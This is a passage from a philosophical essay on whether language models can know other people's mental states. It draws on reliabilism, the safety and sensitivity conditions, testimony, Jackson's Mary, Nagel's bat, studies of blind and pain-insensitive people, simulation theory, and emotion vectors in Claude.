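| Mostly false beliefs | 90 | 10 | 90% | 80% |

On the second test, the rule scores higher than the system that tracks beliefs, even though the rule ignores what the owner saw. OLMo 2 came fairly close to following this rule after the word "thinks". Its results there work out to about 56% on a balanced test, but about 86% on a test where nine in ten stories are about false beliefs. Reporting the two kinds of story separately solves the problem, because the rule then scores 100% on false-belief stories and 0% on true-belief stories.

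The example also raises a problem for reliabilism. The rule is 100% reliable for stories with a missed move, 90% reliable on the second test and 50% reliable on the first. If it has just given the right answer about Sally, it is unclear which of these figures we should use to judge whether the answer came from a reliable process. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because we can describe any process more or less generally, and its reliability changes with the description.

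Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, suggests describing the process, before seeing the results, by the sources of information and the checks that can affect its output. What Sally saw can't affect this rule's answer, so we should expect the rule to fail whenever what she saw matters, whatever it scored on a particular test. Since writers tend to mention beliefs that are false, training text may itself resemble the second test. The rule would do much worse in ordinary life, where people are usually right about where they left their things.

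### Luck

Even a justified true belief can be true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells Bertrand Russell's example of a woman who looks at a clock that shows noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a good reason for her belief, and it is true, but she doesn't know the time.

Suppose the friend is let down about Sunday but hides it well, and her message is curt only because she was typing with one hand on a bus. The model takes the curtness as a sign of disappointment and is right by luck, as the woman with the clock was. Any human reader who reasoned this way would also be right by luck.

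Robert Nozick proposed a condition, which philosophers call sensitivity, that would exclude such cases. A belief is sensitive if the believer, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. In the bus case, the friend would have sent the same message even if she hadn't cared about Sunday, and the model would still have said she felt let down, so its belief is insensitive. If disappointment was what made her curt, she would have written something warmer had she not been disappointed, and the model would presumably have replied differently. Its belief is then sensitive. The model could be in the same internal state in both cases, so inspecting its activations wouldn't reveal which case it was in.

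Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement, because it leads to odd combinations of claims. Suppose the friend rings in tears and the user concludes that she is upset. If she weren't upset, she wouldn't be crying, so the user's belief is sensitive. But if she were faking the tears convincingly, the user would still believe that she wasn't faking, so that belief isn't sensitive. On Nozick's view, the user would therefore know that she is upset without knowing that she isn't merely pretending.

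A more popular condition is safety, which requires that the believer could not easily have been wrong. The belief must be true in every situation close to the actual one in which she forms it in the same way. The model might read the same messages in 100 close variants of the exchange and conclude each time that the friend feels let down. In 85 of them she does, but in the other 15 she is just tired or in a hurry. For Timothy Williamson, even one error in a close situation rules out knowledge. Duncan Pritchard tolerates a few errors as long as none occurs in the very closest situations, but 15 would probably be too many for him too. Williamson admits that how close a situation has to be is vague.

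A language model's correct answer can also come close to being wrong because the model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the user asks the same question ten times, and the model writes "let down" six times and "annoyed with you" four times. If the friend is let down but not annoyed, the same method could easily have produced a false statement about her. Pritchard suggests that a belief in a necessary truth, such as one in mathematics, is unsafe if the same method could easily have led to a different, false belief. It seems reasonable to apply this standard to statements about the friend too.

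So if the two short sentences and the loose plan are the only evidence, the model probably doesn't know that she feels let down. A stranger who read the same messages wouldn't know either. The user might know, having seen how she writes when she is cheerful.

### Knowledge from novels and other people's reports

A model gets its general beliefs about people from what others have written, including the belief that people mind when a friend forgets a plan. People also get many of their beliefs about each other from other people's accounts. Someone who has never gambled can learn from a friend, or from Dostoevsky, how a gambler comes to believe that his luck is about to turn.

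Philosophers call what others tell us testimony, and they disagree about what a hearer needs in order to learn from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that reductionists treat believing a report as a kind of inference and require a lot of the hearer, while anti-reductionists compare it to perception or memory and require less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require the hearer to have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and these reasons can't themselves rest on testimony.

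A model trained only on text seems unable to meet this requirement. A person can be told that her brother is upset and then see him slam a door, but the model can check a report only against other reports. Critics object that the requirement would also stop three-year-olds from learning anything from their parents. Elizabeth Fricker responds that it applies to adults but not to young children. It isn't obvious which group a language model belongs in, since it has read more than any adult but has less independent experience than a child.

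Anti-reductionists say that we may believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it, and some add that we must be alert to such reasons. Jennifer Lackey's character Quinn isn't alert, because he is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but Lackey thinks Quinn doesn't know it, because he would have believed it whatever the evidence against it.

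Training looks rather like Quinn's situation, since it adjusts the network towards every sentence in the text, whether a nurse or a con man wrote it. However, the trained network doesn't treat all of those sentences as true. To predict text well, it has to learn which claims go with which kinds of writing, and it may use this later when a user asks what is true. That could be a modest form of the alertness that Quinn lacks, but the network might only be distinguishing writing styles.

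On another account, a speaker's assurance that something is so justifies the hearer in believing it, provided she recognises that the speaker intends to give her a reason to believe it. A model would then need to understand intentions before it could learn about minds from testimony, and nobody intended to assure it of anything. Lackey's objection to this account supports the view that a model can learn from testimony. She imagines a woman who overhears one friend telling another that the ice cream shop is open. The woman seems as well placed to believe it as the friend being addressed, and a model in training is an eavesdropper of the same kind.

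Novels are a special case, because a novelist who writes that her heroine was jealous isn't reporting a real woman's jealousy. At best, she conveys how people tend to feel. She may be right about that, but novels contain more betrayals than life does, and fewer messages that are curt only because the sender was in a hurry. A reader who relied on novels would probably overestimate how often a curt message means hurt feelings.

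A model may thus have stored what people wrote without inheriting their knowledge. For it to inherit knowledge, Reynolds says, the writers' practice must have corrected mistakes against the facts, and the effects of those corrections must survive in the model. Much writing about minds arguably meets the first part of this condition. For example, a counsellor who has seen couples react badly to her advice will write a better book as a result. But the same body of text includes propaganda and horoscopes, whose writers mainly learn what their audience likes. If a model's generalisation about broken plans comes more from counsellors than from astrologers, it can reasonably be called inherited knowledge, at least by anti-reductionists who think a model can have beliefs. The same case can't be made for a library that contains the same books, because a library doesn't combine them or apply them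 to a new case.

### People in general and this friend

Nothing in the training text describes how this friend felt last Sunday. The model could get knowledge of how people generally feel about missed calls from the text's writers, but it would have to infer how she felt.

A calculation shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. Suppose that 60% of people in her position would feel let down, and that those who do are three times as likely to send a message this curt as those who don't. Her message then raises the odds that she feels let down from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of about 82%. A model might get both figures right from books. But if the user adds that she always writes like this, her curtness is no longer evidence that she feels let down, and the probability returns to 60%. The model could not have learned this fact about her by reading more about people in general.

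Reynolds proposes an experiment that would separate the two kinds of knowledge in medicine. A model would answer some questions about what the guidelines recommend and others about a particular patient's condition. If Reynolds is right, access to records should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring instrument should help mainly with the patient questions. In the friend's case, the equivalent of a measuring instrument would be her earlier messages or, better, a phone call to her.

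*The Polite Liar* (2025) contrasts the statement that Paris is the capital of France with "Your package arrives Tuesday", written by a model with no access to tracking data. The second statement is unjustified even if the package arrives on Tuesday. "She feels let down" falls between the two, because the model has a little evidence about her but writes as if it had much more. The model could ask the user how she usually writes, or say that she may feel let down. In the persuasion game, o3 rarely asked people about their hidden values, so we can't assume that a model will seek such facts without prompting.

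If the user supplies a new fact, the model can revise its view. Reynolds points out that such a correction normally lasts only for the current conversation, unless the system saves it and loads it later. Otherwise, the next user with a similar friend gets the same first guess.

### Who would be the knower

Knowledge usually belongs to someone. When a model writes about the friend, at least three things could be the knower: the network, the assistant character and the whole system.

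The network is the best candidate for having the general knowledge, because training stores regularities about people in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the weights contain nothing about this friend. Lin distinguishes them from contextual memory, which is the text of the current conversation, and from external memory, such as saved notes. Her message is only in contextual memory, so it is gone when a new conversation begins. The same network will also describe her differently on request, and may say she is playing games if asked to write as a cynical uncle. It is hard to say which of these statements the network believes, and Lin denies that models have unified beliefs at all.

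The assistant character is more consistent, because developers train the model to maintain it. But if the character is a role that the network plays, the character's knowledge may be no more real than Sherlock Holmes's knowledge of tobacco ash. Reynolds discusses a similar view from Ruyant, that a chatbot's outputs are props in a game of make-believe. Reynolds replies that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. The user is asking about a real friend, so the reply has to be true of that friend.

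The whole system includes the conversation and any records, tools or people that can still correct the output. Reynolds calls this an arrangement and assesses it instead of the network. That seems right for judging reliability, since a model with her earlier messages is in a better position than one without them. But Reynolds says an arrangement needn't be a subject that thinks. If the user is part of it and rings the friend to check, we would naturally say that the user knows.

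Perhaps none of the three is stable enough to have beliefs. If knowledge requires belief, then no part of the machine knows how the friend feels. *The Polite Liar* accepts this and still assesses a model's outputs as claims that can be more or less justified. The user may also come to know how the friend feels from the machine, even if the machine doesn't know. In another of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher follows the textbook and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from Homo erectus, though she doesn't believe it. Lackey thinks the pupils can come to know this from her, although she doesn't know it herself. Many philosophers disagree because they think testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker has. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) allows that an AI system may transmit knowledge, but not in the way a person does by asserting something.

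The teacher's case is only partly comparable, though, because somebody behind the textbook knew about evolution and nobody behind the model knew about the friend. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) distinguishes informants, whose word we take, from mere sources of information like thermometers, and says that people treat AI systems as informants on matters of fact. The user could still learn about the friend's feelings from the model as one learns from a thermometer, but would need some idea of how often it is right about people like this friend, and hardly any user has that.

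### Knowing and understanding

If the friend's sister tells the user that she feels let down, the user may know it without understanding why. Understanding would mean seeing that her disappointment came from expecting a call, that an apology might ease it, and that a joke about her bad memory for dates might not. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's definition of understanding as causal knowledge about concepts. Someone can know isolated facts, but understanding requires grasping how they are connected. Many of GPT-4o's predictions and explanations of Jason's choices were right individually, but they fitted together too poorly to count as understanding.

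According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge". This is a limited kind of knowledge, made up of statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. Goddu and colleagues thought this proposal too generous. On a test full of false beliefs, the rule about where the owner left the object might count as instrumental knowledge, which suggests that the category includes some very shallow abilities.

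The user who hears from the sister that the friend feels let down has no explanation for it but still understands what being let down is. Tiehen denies that a model understands even that. If he is right that a model lacks the concept of disappointment, it can't believe that the friend is disappointed, so it can't know this on any account of knowledge that requires belief. If a model has the concept but understands little about the causes and effects of disappointment, it could know from the friend's earlier messages that she feels let down and still give the user bad advice about what to say to her.

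## What having a mental state adds to knowledge of it

Someone who has had a mental state may know something about it that explanations leave out. Suppose a widow writes that she still takes two cups out of the cupboard every morning. A neighbour whose own husband died last year and a language model both read the message and correctly conclude that the widow is grieving. But the neighbour also knows what it is like to grieve for a husband. If the model has no conscious experience, it doesn't know this. Philosophers disagree about what this extra knowledge consists of, and therefore about what the model would be missing.

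### Nagel's bat

The neighbour's extra knowledge is phenomenological. He knows what grief is like because he has grieved. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel chose bats because nearly everyone believes they have experiences, and because most of them find their way by sonar, a sense people lack. We can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down in an attic, but Nagel objects that we would learn only what it would be like for us to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

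We can tell from bats' bodies and behaviour that sonar is a form of three-dimensional perception, and we believe that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. Nagel calls this a "schematic conception" because it leaves out the specific character of the bat's experiences.

Nagel thinks one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough, because the point of view needed to understand a feeling is a type that many people can share. He allows for degrees of similarity, so someone who knew what it was like to detect nearby objects by clicking their tongue or tapping a cane, as some blind people do, might be able to roughly imagine a bat's sonar. The neighbour never met the widow's husband, but he is similar enough to her to understand much of what she feels.

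A model without experience would have no point of view to start from. On Nagel's account, its conception of grief could only be schematic, but it could still be correct and detailed. It might include the facts that grief comes in waves, returns on anniversaries and can be mixed with relief after a long illness. Nagel hoped for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences to those who can't have them. He thought it could tell a person born blind much more about seeing, especially its structure, than comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet", though it would always leave something out.

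### Mary and the tomato

Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) makes the best-known case that experience gives us knowledge we can't get any other way. Jackson imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies colour vision through a black-and-white screen. She learns everything physical about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something.

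In a later reply to critics, *What Mary Didn't Know* (Jackson, 1986), he put the argument like this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since leaving the room teaches her something new about them.
3. Therefore, there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

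Jackson argued against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. Whether a model could know what grief is like depends more on the second premise and on exactly what Mary learns about other people.

In this argument, "physical" covers the causes and effects of people's inner states as well as the chemistry of their brains. So Mary already has in full the causal understanding that Tiehen says language models lack. If she is still missing something, better causal knowledge would not give it to a model either.

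Jackson stresses that Mary learns about other people's experiences. Before her release she had never experienced red, so there was nothing about her own experience of red for her to know. When she sees the tomato, she realises that other people's experiences of red had always had a feature she didn't know about. He also says that the argument does not depend on Mary having a weak imagination, because if she had known everything about seeing red, she would not have needed to imagine it.

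Most people share Jackson's intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Qualia* mentions a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while she was in the room. Dennett disagrees, arguing that if she knew everything physical, nobody could fool her with a blue banana because she would recognise that the colour was wrong. It is hard to judge what someone with complete physical knowledge could work out, because no one has ever had it.

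Jackson later rejected his own knowledge argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that one could in principle deduce how red looks from enough information about the physical world. If he is right, complete physical knowledge of grief could in principle replace having grieved. But no language model has anything close to complete physical knowledge of a grieving person, so his conclusion would not help a model much in practice.

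### What Mary gains

Philosophers who agree that Mary gains something have given four main accounts of what she gains. Each has a different implication for a model that reads the widow's message.

Jackson originally held that Mary learns a new fact about other people. On this view, the widow's grief has a feature that is obvious to her and known to the neighbour but not to the model. The model's knowledge of her would be incomplete because it would lack this fact.

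A model, unlike Mary, has read thousands of descriptions of how grief feels, but it may not learn everything about the feeling from them. Paul Churchland imagined that Mary also hears lectures about how colours look, given by someone who rejects physicalism, and said that she would still seem to learn something on her release. Jackson agreed, and replied that she could learn some things about colour experiences from such lectures, but not everything. For example, she could learn that the experience of yellow differs from that of blue nearly as much as white differs from black. Similarly, a model could learn from widows' memoirs that grief is more like homesickness than like anger, and still not know how grief or homesickness feels.

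David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that when Mary first sees red, she gains the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, but learns no new fact. If they are right, the model lacks the neighbour's ability to recall his own grief and imagine how he would react if someone put the second cup away, but it need not be missing any fact about the widow. It might predict her reaction equally well by some other method.

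Jackson replied by extending the story of Mary. Suppose she heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds while she was in the room. After seeing the tomato, she wonders whether she knows what other people's experiences are like or is just generalising from her own. She can't be wondering about her abilities, because those stay the same whichever answer she gives. So she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact about other people.

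Other critics argue that a person can have either the abilities or the knowledge without the other. Earl Conee and Torin Alter describe someone who can't imagine colours at all but still knows what green looks like while she stares at something green. Conee also imagines Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is very good at visualising a shade between two others. Someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red, both of which she has seen. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she imagines it, she doesn't know what it is like.

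Martha's case also shows that having one experience can help someone imagine a similar one they haven't had. Someone who has lost a parent, for example, might be able to partly imagine losing a husband. A model with no experience would have no similar experience to start from.

Conee argues that when Mary first sees the color, she becomes acquainted with the experience of red. He thinks acquaintance is a separate kind of knowledge from knowing facts or knowing how to do something, and that having an experience is the most direct way to be aware of what it is like. On this account, a model could know every truth about the widow's grief, including that she has it, without being acquainted with grief. Critics reply that acquaintance also puts someone in a position to learn new facts, since Mary can now think, of the experience she is having, "So this is what other people have when they look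 at tomatoes."

Brian Loar and many other physicalists hold that Mary comes to know, in a new way, a fact she already knew. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, even though both are Venus. Loar thought that Mary gains a phenomenal concept, which lets her recognise an experience while she has it and think about it directly. On this view, a model could know the same fact about the widow as the neighbour does, but it would lack the concept he uses to think about it.

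The comparison with Venus has a weakness, because "morning star" and "evening star" pick out the planet by two different properties, its visibility in the morning and its visibility in the evening. Critics say that Mary's two ways of thinking about red experiences would likewise need two properties, and that the second property would not be physical. Loar replied that a phenomenal concept refers to the experience directly, without picking it out by any further property.

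Derek Ball and Michael Tye doubt that there are concepts one can have only through experience. They point out that people have many concepts by relying on other speakers, as Burge's patient did with "arthritis". Mary could have the concept of red experiences in this way before her release, and by the same reasoning a model might have the concept of grief. Alter accepts that Mary may have the concept in this sense, but says she masters it only when she sees red.

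Philosophers have been arguing about these accounts for over forty years. But Mary, while still in the room, knows that people have red experiences when they look at tomatoes, and none of the accounts implies otherwise. So even if experience adds a new fact about the widow's grief, a model without experience might still know that she is grieving.

### What a mentalizing statement claims

The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates the two kinds of knowledge with a variation on Mary's case. Marianna also grows up in a black-and-white environment, but she moves to a house with coloured chairs and abstract paintings, and no view of the sky. She now knows what it is like to see blue. But when someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and asks which one looks like the sky to other people, she may choose the red one, because she still doesn't know that other people experience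 blue when they look at the sky.

A boy whose dog has died may know what grief is like without realising that his grandfather's long silences come from the same feeling. His own experience helps him recognise his grandfather's grief only if he can connect that experience with the evidence about his grandfather.

Marianna's friends could also have told her, before she ever saw a colour, that the sky looks blue to people. Nida-Rümelin says that Marianna would then have believed this in a non-phenomenal sense, and that after seeing blue and the sky, she could believe it in a phenomenal sense too. The same sentence can express either belief. When the neighbour says "She is grieving", he may be thinking of a feeling he remembers. If a model has no experience, it could have at most the non-phenomenal belief, but their statements about the widow are true under the same conditions.

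Someone who makes an ordinary mentalizing statement therefore claims that a person is in a certain state, and sometimes explains why, but doesn't claim to have been in that state. Someone who says "I know how you feel" does claim phenomenological knowledge, so the statement would be false coming from a model with no experience. "It must feel as if part of you is missing" falls between the two, because it describes how the grief feels, but a speaker could have learned the comparison from other widows. Epifani and colleagues require lived experience for all psychological knowledge of mental states, so they in effect treat every attribution like "I know how you feel".

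Experience might still affect how accurate ordinary attributions are. For example, someone who had never felt grief might recognise it reliably but underestimate how bad it was. Psychologists have studied people who lack one kind of experience to find out how much they know about it.

### What people born blind know about seeing

Knut Nordby was a psychologist who specialised in colour vision and could see no colours at all, which made him close to a real-life Mary. Most people born blind have no such training, but they also know a surprising amount about vision.

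In 2019, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared 25 adults who had been blind from birth with 22 sighted adults. Participants judged how similar in meaning the verbs were in about 2,000 pairs. Some verbs were about looking, such as "peek" and "stare", or giving off light, such as "glow" and "blink". Others were about touch, sound, movement or perception in general. For the visual verbs, the researchers could not tell the two groups' judgments apart. Blind participants distinguished a brief look from a long or intense one, and a steady light from an intermittent one. On verbs of touch and sound, the blind participants agreed with one another more closely than the sighted participants did.

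These judgments concern the meanings of words, which people could learn largely from how others use them. In the same year, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny tested what people knew about how animals look. Twenty blind adults and two groups of sighted adults ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

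Blind people's answers suggested that they worked out what an animal looked like from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. This is knowledge by inference, though the inferences aren't always right. If blind people had mainly memorised descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people find it the easiest of these features to put into words.

Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in what blind adults know about the colours of objects. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. They also reasoned similarly about made-up objects. So blind people can understand why objects have the colours they do, even when they don't know some of those colours.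 A language model probably gets the individual colours right more often, because "yellow banana" is common in text, but that doesn't show that it has the same understanding of why bananas are yellow.

### Judging pain without having felt it

Pain is a harder test, because the word seems to refer mostly to the feeling. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied 12 patients with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which people grow up without feeling ordinary pain from injuries. The patients didn't wince or pull away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied heat and cold that would normally be painful (Neurocritic, 2006, *Misery and Empathy*).

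The patients and a larger group of other people then judged pain in three ways:

| What they judged | What they had to go on | How the patients' judgments compared |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations | Short descriptions, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | No difference for other people's pain |
| Faces | People's expressions | Very similar tendency to infer pain |
| Videos of accidents | The accident, with no visible or audible sign of pain | Lower and more variable ratings |

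The videos showed, for instance, a boxer badly straining his ankle and a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The patients also reported weaker unpleasant emotions while watching. They apparently knew that drilling a tooth hurts and could recognise a pained face, but were worse at judging pain when nobody expressed it.

We don't know how much the accidents hurt, so lower ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. But the patients disagreed with one another more than other people did, which suggests at least some of them were wrong. With only 12 patients, the study could also have missed modest differences in the other two tasks.

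The patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about how readily they shared other people's emotions in general gave higher pain ratings, both for faces and for accidents. The comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues suggest that someone who can't draw on past pain is likely to underestimate other people's pain unless they have enough empathy to make up for this.

A brain-imaging study of 13 patients and a comparison group of 13 other people supports this explanation. The British Psychological Society reports that when patients watched painful scenes, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in brain regions involved in taking another person's perspective. The comparison group showed no such relationship.

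The difference between the tasks may matter for language models too. People who had never felt pain did as well as others on descriptions of injuries, which are the kind of evidence that text provides most directly. A model might have more trouble with a user who writes "Came off the treadmill this morning, anyway, about that invoice" without mentioning pain. However, text also contains plenty of information about how much such falls hurt, so researchers would have to test this.

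### How far the comparison goes

People born blind and patients who can't feel pain lack one kind of experience but have many others. Someone born blind has touched, heard and smelled things all her life. She can compare a peek with a quick touch, and she knows what it is like to find out where something is. The patients who couldn't feel pain had presumably been frightened, exhausted and sad. They knew what it is like to want something to stop, which is much of what is bad about pain. Danziger and colleagues' results suggest that the patients relied on their other feelings, since general empathy mattered much more for them.

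They had also lived with people who did feel pain and could watch them limp and hear them complain. Many people born blind can ask a sighted friend whether a shirt matches a pair of trousers and learn from her answer that they were wrong. A model trained only on text can't do either during training.

These studies are good evidence against the claim that a person must have had a particular experience to know that others have it, but much weaker evidence about a system that has had no experiences at all. If a person's knowledge of unfamiliar states depends on familiar ones, as Nagel thought, lacking all experience might limit knowledge of mental states far more than lacking one kind. We can't test this on people, because no one who can answer questions lacks all experience.

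### What models recover from text

In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' concepts with people's. They used existing ratings of about 4,400 words. People had rated what each word stands for by, for instance, how pleasant or exciting it is, how strongly they experience it through sight, smell or sensations inside the body, and how much they use their hands or mouth when dealing with it. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, all now old models, to rate the same words.

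The models' ratings were closest to people's for features that don't depend on the senses or movement, such as pleasantness. They were less similar for sensory features and least similar for features that involve movement. Models that had also learned from images matched people better on visual features, which suggests that part of the gap came from learning from text alone.

Grief has features of both kinds. It is unpleasant, and these results suggest that text conveys this well. People also describe a tight throat and heavy limbs, and text may convey less about the role these sensations play.

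But a rating of how strongly people experience lemons through taste is an ordinary fact about people, and someone who had never tasted anything could learn it. The ratings therefore don't measure phenomenological knowledge. The gap shows that these models lacked some ordinary knowledge about human experience, and a model could close it without knowing what a lemon tastes like.

Having a body may partly explain why blind people did so well with verbs of vision while the models did poorly with sensory ratings. But the blind people compared the meanings of verbs, while the models rated how strongly one senses something. We would have to give both the same test before we could say how much a body helps.

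### If models have experiences

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), Shevlin describes experts as deeply divided over whether language models have any experience. He sets that question aside because one can ask whether models have states like beliefs without settling it. He points out that psychologists often study unconscious attitudes and perception. He regards pain as a harder case, since many people think the feeling is part of what "pain" means.

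If models have no experience, they have no phenomenological knowledge. What a model would then miss about the widow's grief depends on what Mary gains when she first sees color. If Jackson's original view was right, there is a truth about the widow's grief that the model can't know. If Lewis, Conee or Loar was right, the model lacks an ability, an acquaintance or a way of thinking about that grief, but it need not be missing any fact. On all these views, the model could still know that the widow is grieving if it meets the other conditions for knowledge.

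Even if language models have experiences, they may not know what grief is like. A model's experiences might resemble ours even less than a bat's do. Bats are mammals that eat, flee and look after their young, whereas a language model has no body and has never lost anyone it lived with. By Nagel's requirement of similarity, the model would then be no better placed to know what grief is like than we are to know what a bat's sonar is like.

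Even a model that had felt something like grief would face Marianna's difficulty. It would have to connect its own feeling with the word "grief" and with what the widow feels when she takes out the second cup. People usually learn to do this with help from others, such as an adult who sees a child crying over a dead pet and tells him that he is sad. When a model is trained on text, nobody notices what it is feeling and names the feeling for it. The model would learn to use "grief" from human writing whether or not it felt anything, so its saying "I have felt grief too" would be poor evidence that it had.

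## Whether knowing another mind requires simulating it

The neighbour who lost his own husband might also use that experience to work out how the widow feels. When he reads that she still takes out two cups, he could imagine doing the same and notice how sad the thought makes him. Simulation theorists hold that people understand one another largely in this way, by imagining themselves in the other person's position and reasoning or feeling from there. If this is the only way, a system without feelings would not know what grief is like, or even ordinary facts about people, such as that the widow is grieving.

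Simulation theory has two main rivals. One, which Tiehen assumes, is that people apply a theory about what causes mental states and what those states cause. The other is that people often perceive anger or joy directly in someone's face and gestures.

### The missed flights

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two men, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both their planes were due to leave. Crane's plane left on time, but Tees's left late, five minutes before they arrived. When asked which man would be more upset, 96% of people said Tees.

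The philosopher Alvin Goldman doubted that all these people had a theory about near misses. He suggested that they imagined themselves in each man's place and noticed that Tees's case felt worse. Defenders of the theory account can reply that most adults know that near misses are more annoying, even if they have never put it into words.

If the theory account is right, learning only from text does not in principle prevent a model from knowing mental states, because people can write a theory down. Novels and newspapers also describe many near misses, and a model could learn from them that near misses and annoyance go together. It would still have to grasp that the near miss causes the annoyance. A correct answer about Tees would be weak evidence that it does, because the example has been in print since 1982 and the model might remember it.

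Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Goldman developed simulation theory in the 1980s, and their versions have different implications for language models. For Goldman, someone who simulates Tees creates pretend versions of his beliefs and desires and lets her own mind process them without acting on the result. She then identifies the state she ends up in and attributes it to him. Gordon thinks she doesn't need to identify her own state. She imagines the world from Tees's position, with the plane just gone, and responds to it. Gordon also thinks people rarely look inward even to report their own beliefs, and that someone asked whether he believes it will rain normally considers the clouds.

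### Reasoning from someone else's premises

Heal's version seems the easiest for a language model to satisfy. She calls it co-cognition, which means thinking about the same subject matter as another person to work out what they will conclude. Suppose Priya wants to predict whether Tom will expect to catch his bus. Tom believes that his train leaves at 6:10 and takes 40 minutes, and that the bus leaves at 7:00. Priya works out that such a train would arrive at 6:50, so she predicts that he will expect to catch the bus. Even if she knows that the 6:10 isn't running that day, she reasons from his beliefs about the timetable instead of her own.

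Priya doesn't need a theory of how Tom reasons about timetables. Heal argues that no theory could predict people's inferences in general, because people have beliefs about everything from buses to inheritance tax, and what they infer depends on the subject. Such a theory would have to include most of what people know about those subjects.

Co-cognition requires a model to reason from premises that conflict with its own information, but it does not require feelings or a body. GPT-5 could apparently reason this way when a character in a story had missed a change. The models that denied that a speaker believed his own false claim about the octothorpe did worse, because their information about the symbol interfered with this reasoning.

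The method also works only to the extent that the two parties reason alike. A model that never makes arithmetic mistakes will overestimate Tom if he is tired and adds wrongly. Heal accepts that people need other methods to predict the effects of conditions such as tiredness or drunkenness. If a model's thinking is purely associative, as some philosophers suspect, it isn't reasoning from Tom's premises, though it may still predict his conclusion correctly.

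### Re-enacting feelings

Re-enacting Tees's annoyance takes more than following his reasoning. Goldman thinks people often recognise an emotion in a face by starting to feel it themselves. Epifani and colleagues rely on a related theory, Vittorio Gallese and Corrado Sinigaglia's embodied simulation, in which people also reuse their own bodily processes. Support for it comes partly from mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so.

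If people could recognise a feeling only by having it, those who lack it should fail to recognise it. In the 1990s, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues studied a woman with damage to both amygdalae, brain structures important for fear. She felt little fear and had trouble recognising it in photographs of faces, as Goldman's account predicts. But she could describe situations that would frighten people. In 2005, Adolphs and colleagues reported that she hardly looked at the eyes in the photographs, and that she recognised fear normally when they told her to look there. Her difficulty with faces therefore seems to have come largely from not looking at the eyes.

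Most evidence for this kind of simulation concerns faces and movements, which a reader of text doesn't see. People who had never felt pain judged the pain in written descriptions of injuries as well as other people did. So people don't seem to need to re-enact a particular feeling to recognise it from a description, though those who had never felt pain had many other feelings they could draw on.

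A language model has no body, so it can't simulate another mind the way Gallese and Sinigaglia describe. A less demanding version of the idea would require only that the model have a state that influences its own behavior, as annoyance influences a person's, and that it reuse that state when working out how someone else feels.

### Playing a disappointed person

Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles, usually that of the helpful assistant. They call the network a simulator, meaning that it produces characters' words. This doesn't imply that the network simulates anyone in Goldman's sense.

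"Role Play with Large Language Models" describes a guessing game in which a chatbot has to think of an object and answer questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it apparently never settled on one. Likewise, a model that writes "I was so disappointed" in a character's voice may not have settled what the character was hoping for. But a novelist can also imagine a character's disappointment without having decided what the character was hoping for.

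Dennett raised a problem for simulation theory that also applies to role play. If he tried to predict what a suspension bridge would do in a high wind by pretending to be one, his prediction would depend on what he knew about bridges, so he would be using a theory. Goldman replied that pretending to be another person is different, because the pretender's mind works like the other person's and can predict what the other person will do without a theory.

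By this standard, a model that plays Tom can simulate his reasoning if it reaches his conclusions with the same processes it uses for its own answers. But a model with no feelings that plays a disappointed person would, like Dennett with the bridge, have to rely on what it had learned about how disappointed people talk and act. Researchers can investigate whether models have any internal states that function as feelings.

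### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write stories about a character who feels one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result was an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a direction in the activations that stands for that emotion, such as desperation.

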